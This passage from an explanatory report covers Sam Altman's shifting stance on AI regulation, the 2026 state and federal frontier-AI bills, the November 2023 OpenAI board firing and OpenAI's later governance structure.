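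Altman called the charge "transparently, intellectually dishonest" on stage with Chang. The exemption for smaller developers supports him, since his rule would initially have applied to OpenAI and a few other large companies. But capture could happen even if his intentions were good, because the first companies to reach the threshold would have the most expertise to offer the regulator and could shape tests that later challengers had to pay for and pass.

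### Altman's later positions

In November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Altman said that current AI did not need heavy regulation. According to Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, he thought the world might want collective supervision once a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world.

In 2023 Altman asked for checks before release, at least for the most powerful models, but he argued against them in his Senate testimony of May 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether the standards agency NIST needed to set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses all said yes. Altman still accepted "some guardrails" and agreed with Senator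 Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk.

thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington, which had moved from restraining AI to beating China. That explanation fits the evidence better than a lasting plan to shut out rivals, because a company that wanted licensing as a barrier would have kept asking for it.

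By September 2026 Altman was again stressing official scrutiny. The Trump administration reviewed Astra before release under a scheme that can give officials access for up to 30 days. The scheme is voluntary, "but we of course did it", Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the review was. Altman also said he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony.

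States acted before the federal government. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audit rule. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, though their other requirements differ.

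| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
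| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, plus approval before release of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, plus government evaluators inside companies, developer liability and possible limits on the pace of capability growth |

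Among the states, Illinois comes closest to the outside audits Altman wanted in 2023. The MONITOR Act resembles both his certification plan and the kind of requirement he attacked in 2025. Reporting deadlines that counted only from when OpenAI discovered an incident would have helped little with many of its 2026 incidents.

In December 2026 Altman asked for something stronger than certification. On the podcast where he said the world was on the eve of the singularity, he called for limits on how fast and how far companies may take recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities without human help. According to Sanders, governments would also need to limit how intelligent models become relative to people, because things people cannot understand may be harder to control. As a "natural-born tech accelerationist", Altman found this difficult to accept, and he did not think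 the limit had to last forever, since people would get smarter too.

Altman said his confidence that nothing would go wrong with unrestricted self-improvement was "not super-high". That does not directly contradict the "very high" chance of a good future he gave Chang, because a good future could include limits that prevent the dangerous step. But his doubt makes his optimism depend more on governments, and among the main federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would let them limit the pace of capability growth. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

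## The board's power to fire Altman: the claim and the test of November 2023

Besides the outside constraints of certification and federal rules, Altman described a check within OpenAI. When Chang asked on stage why anyone should trust him, he replied, "You shouldn't." He said he had no super-voting shares and that the board could fire him, adding, "I think that's important." According to Fast Company Middle East, he then said that the benefits of AI, access to it and its governance belong to "humanity as a whole", and that people should not trust one company with it, "and certainly not one person".

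Founders such as Mark Zuckerberg use super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, to keep control of companies they only partly own. Going without them would be a real concession at an ordinary company, where shareholders elect the directors. It meant much less at OpenAI, where shareholders had no vote on the board and the directors chose their own successors. Altman's claim that the board could fire him therefore depended on those directors.

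### Why the board could dismiss him

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and found within a few years that it needed billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2019) announced a limited-profit subsidiary to raise the money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors signed documents, with a warning in a large purple box, accepting that OpenAI's charter came before their financial interests. Fortune (2023) quoted an observer who was surprised that people who supplied so much capital had no control over its use.

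Two further rules protected the board's independence. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told the summit audience that he held no stake apart from an "immaterial" interest through Y Combinator. According to Robison, he had originally declined shares to help keep most of the board independent. She also quotes his mentor Paul Graham, who said Altman would do a job that didn't make him richer either because he had enough money or because "he likes power". If Altman did the job for power, the board could take that away by firing him.

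The bylaws let a majority of directors remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley was an entrepreneur, and Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. A majority now took four votes instead of five, so everyone except Altman and Brockman had to agree to remove Altman.

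### Five days in November

Around midday in San Francisco on Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors dismissed Altman over a video call. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Microsoft's executives learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

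On Saturday, some directors called Altman about coming back. Investors were also pressing for his return. The board agreed in principle to resign but missed the deadline for a deal. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices with Nadella as mediator. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

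On Monday, Microsoft said Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and it offered to match the pay of OpenAI staff who followed them. That day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first, according to Pringle. Sutskever signed too and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

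Altman returned as chief executive on Wednesday 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

In his June remark, Altman described the board's power to fire him but did not predict that the board would use it. Some people still read the remark as a sign that he expected to be fired, and an Analytics India Magazine headline said that he "already knew". Altman told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that he had been "super confused, super caught off-guard". He had an interest in presenting himself that way, but he learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand, and there is no evidence that he had prepared for it. Sutskever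 later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, so some doubts predated the interview, but this does not show that Altman knew of them.

### Legal power and effective power

The board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it. Effective power would also have required it to keep him out and still have a working company. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, set the June remark beside the verdict of the philosopher Toby Ord: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Strictly speaking, the board did fire him, but it could not make the decision last without consequences it was unwilling to accept.

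No law obliged the directors to give way. They could have kept Shear and let the staff leave, and a nonprofit with a duty to humanity might in principle accept losing its company if the company had become dangerous. Microsoft's offer weakened the case for doing so, because the staff could have continued much of the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them. If the directors had held firm, they would probably have lost the company without stopping the work they were supposed to supervise.

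Sutskever's explanation for changing sides fits this account. He testified in 2026 that he signed the letter to try to save OpenAI from destruction, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

The letter itself is weaker evidence that employees thought the board was wrong, because they could have signed it out of loyalty, financial interest or fear. At Davos, Altman called the letter proof of their commitment, because a mass resignation would have destroyed shares that made up most of many employees' wealth. But reinstating him was also the surest way to protect those shares. Investors were preparing to buy employees' stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale at risk. Toner later said many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

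Microsoft's role is also disputed. Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return and said he had wanted to stabilise OpenAI, while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. A lawyer for Musk called Nadella "instrumental" in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Both accounts could be true, since a standing job offer to nearly the whole company puts pressure on its board whatever the motive.

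The dismissal still had some effect. Altman lost his board seat for about four months and had to accept an investigation supervised by a board that included neither him nor Brockman. The old directors had enough bargaining power to win those terms, though they could not remove him permanently.

### Altman's account and the directors' account

Altman's interpretation changed in the months after his return. At Davos he said that the board "did have all of the power there", and Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, interrupted to credit pressure from employees for his return. He also wanted the board to have "some accountability". In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the board had been legally able to fire him but that in practice it had not quite worked, which he called its own kind of governance failure. He acknowledged that this made his old assurance harder to repeat. He still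 did not want super-voting control, and he said he would like the board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as practical.

Toner gave her account that May. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright to the board. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing firing him. She rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened the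 board.

If Toner is right, the board's problem began well before the staff letter. Directors who meet occasionally depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a company. Their power to fire him for misconduct is of little use if he can keep the misconduct from them. Firing him is also hard to justify to employees if the evidence is many small incidents, each with an innocent explanation, which Toner said Altman always had.

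The law firm WilmerHale completed its investigation in March 2024, after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

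These findings do not fully vindicate Altman. A board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes, even when his conduct does not require it. WilmerHale and Toner agree that trust had collapsed, and the summary does not settle whether Altman was to blame. OpenAI released no full written report. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

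Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought much of the evidence into court in the spring of 2026. Toner testified by video that the dismissal had no single cause and followed a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She had also put her name at the top of the letter demanding his return, which suggests that people could doubt his honesty and still think the company would not survive without him.

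Altman testified that he was an honest businessperson, had not tried to deceive the board and had suffered "an incredible betrayal". He attributed part of the conflict to misunderstandings. Musk had asked the court to remove him as an officer and director, which the 2023 board had not managed to do permanently. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and alleged enrichment, so the verdict did not settle who was right about Altman's firing.

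### Who could fire him now

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors. OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan, and the restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and weigh the interests of others besides its shareholders.

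OpenAI Group's directors would now normally decide whether to keep Altman as chief executive. If they refused to remove him, the Foundation could replace them with directors who would. The Foundation appoints the whole Group board and can change it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

| | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body that can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace |
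| Directors | 6, including Altman | 11 at the Foundation, 10 of them also at the Group, including Altman on both |
| Votes for a majority | 4 | 6 on either board |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Profits above investors' caps | About 26 percent of the Group's shares when the restructuring closed, with rights to more |

The two boards are hardly independent of each other. Only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not the other. OpenAI promised a second such director within a year, but had not named one by September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. In November, after the deadline had passed, OpenAI's page still described the change as still to come. The group also notes that two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince,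 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. D'Angelo is the only director left who voted to fire Altman. A recent addition, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI secures the Foundation's powers for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to create other shares that vote on directors, with certain exceptions for an existing class. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares if its board agrees, and it must tell the attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control. The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint the Group's directors as "sole" but does not describe its power to remove them that way, so others might also be able to remove them.

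Under the same agreement, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly defined those matters. The definition could be decisive in a repeat of 2023. If directors thought that a chief executive was misleading them about safety tests, they could treat his dismissal as a safety decision. If they thought he was misleading them about business deals, they could weigh the enormous cost to shareholders of dismissing him.

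The Foundation would also have more to lose. Its stake and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If firing Altman cut their value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose nearly $17 billion, about two thirds of the $25 billion that Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* for health research and protection against AI's risks. At the start of 2025, the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand. Because its new wealth pays for its charitable work, directors have a charitable reason to avoid upsetting investors.

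Outside shareholders could add to that pressure. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public. Altman put the plan on hold in September, citing safety, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights would survive a public sale. Even if they did, a falling share price could make them expensive to use.

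The Foundation's safety committee has a narrower power that may be easier to use. It can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. A delay costs money but gives employees little reason to resign, so the committee can act without risking the whole company. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. But it may lack the means to supervise closely. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff, and it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face breach.

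### Altman's financial interests

Altman said in 2023 that he held no OpenAI shares. In September 2024 Taylor said the board had discussed giving Altman equity but had decided nothing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman* (2024). Altman still had no direct stake in May 2026, when he confirmed in court that he kept an indirect one through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

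Altman has large interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. His holdings in nine of them were worth more than $2 billion, according to a court document reported in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal, but that he recused himself on both sides of the 2024 agreement. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal. Recusal keeps him out of the final decision, although his earlier recommendation may still influence it. Even without owning OpenAI shares, he has therefore had a financial interest in its choices, and directors need full disclosure from him to judge such deals.

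### A say for the public

OpenAI has done little to put its governance in the hands of humanity. A month before the interview, it had offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. Those experiments concerned rules for models and gave nobody a vote on the company. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission to gather public views on its philanthropy, again without giving the public control. Altman argued in June 2026 that AI should be broadly distributed, but wide access to AI would not by itself give the public a say in who runs OpenAI.

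Public officials have gained some influence. California's attorney general can meet senior OpenAI staff every quarter, and the Group must publish yearly reports on its progress towards the mission. Only Delaware's voters elect the state's attorney general, but under state law that official represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
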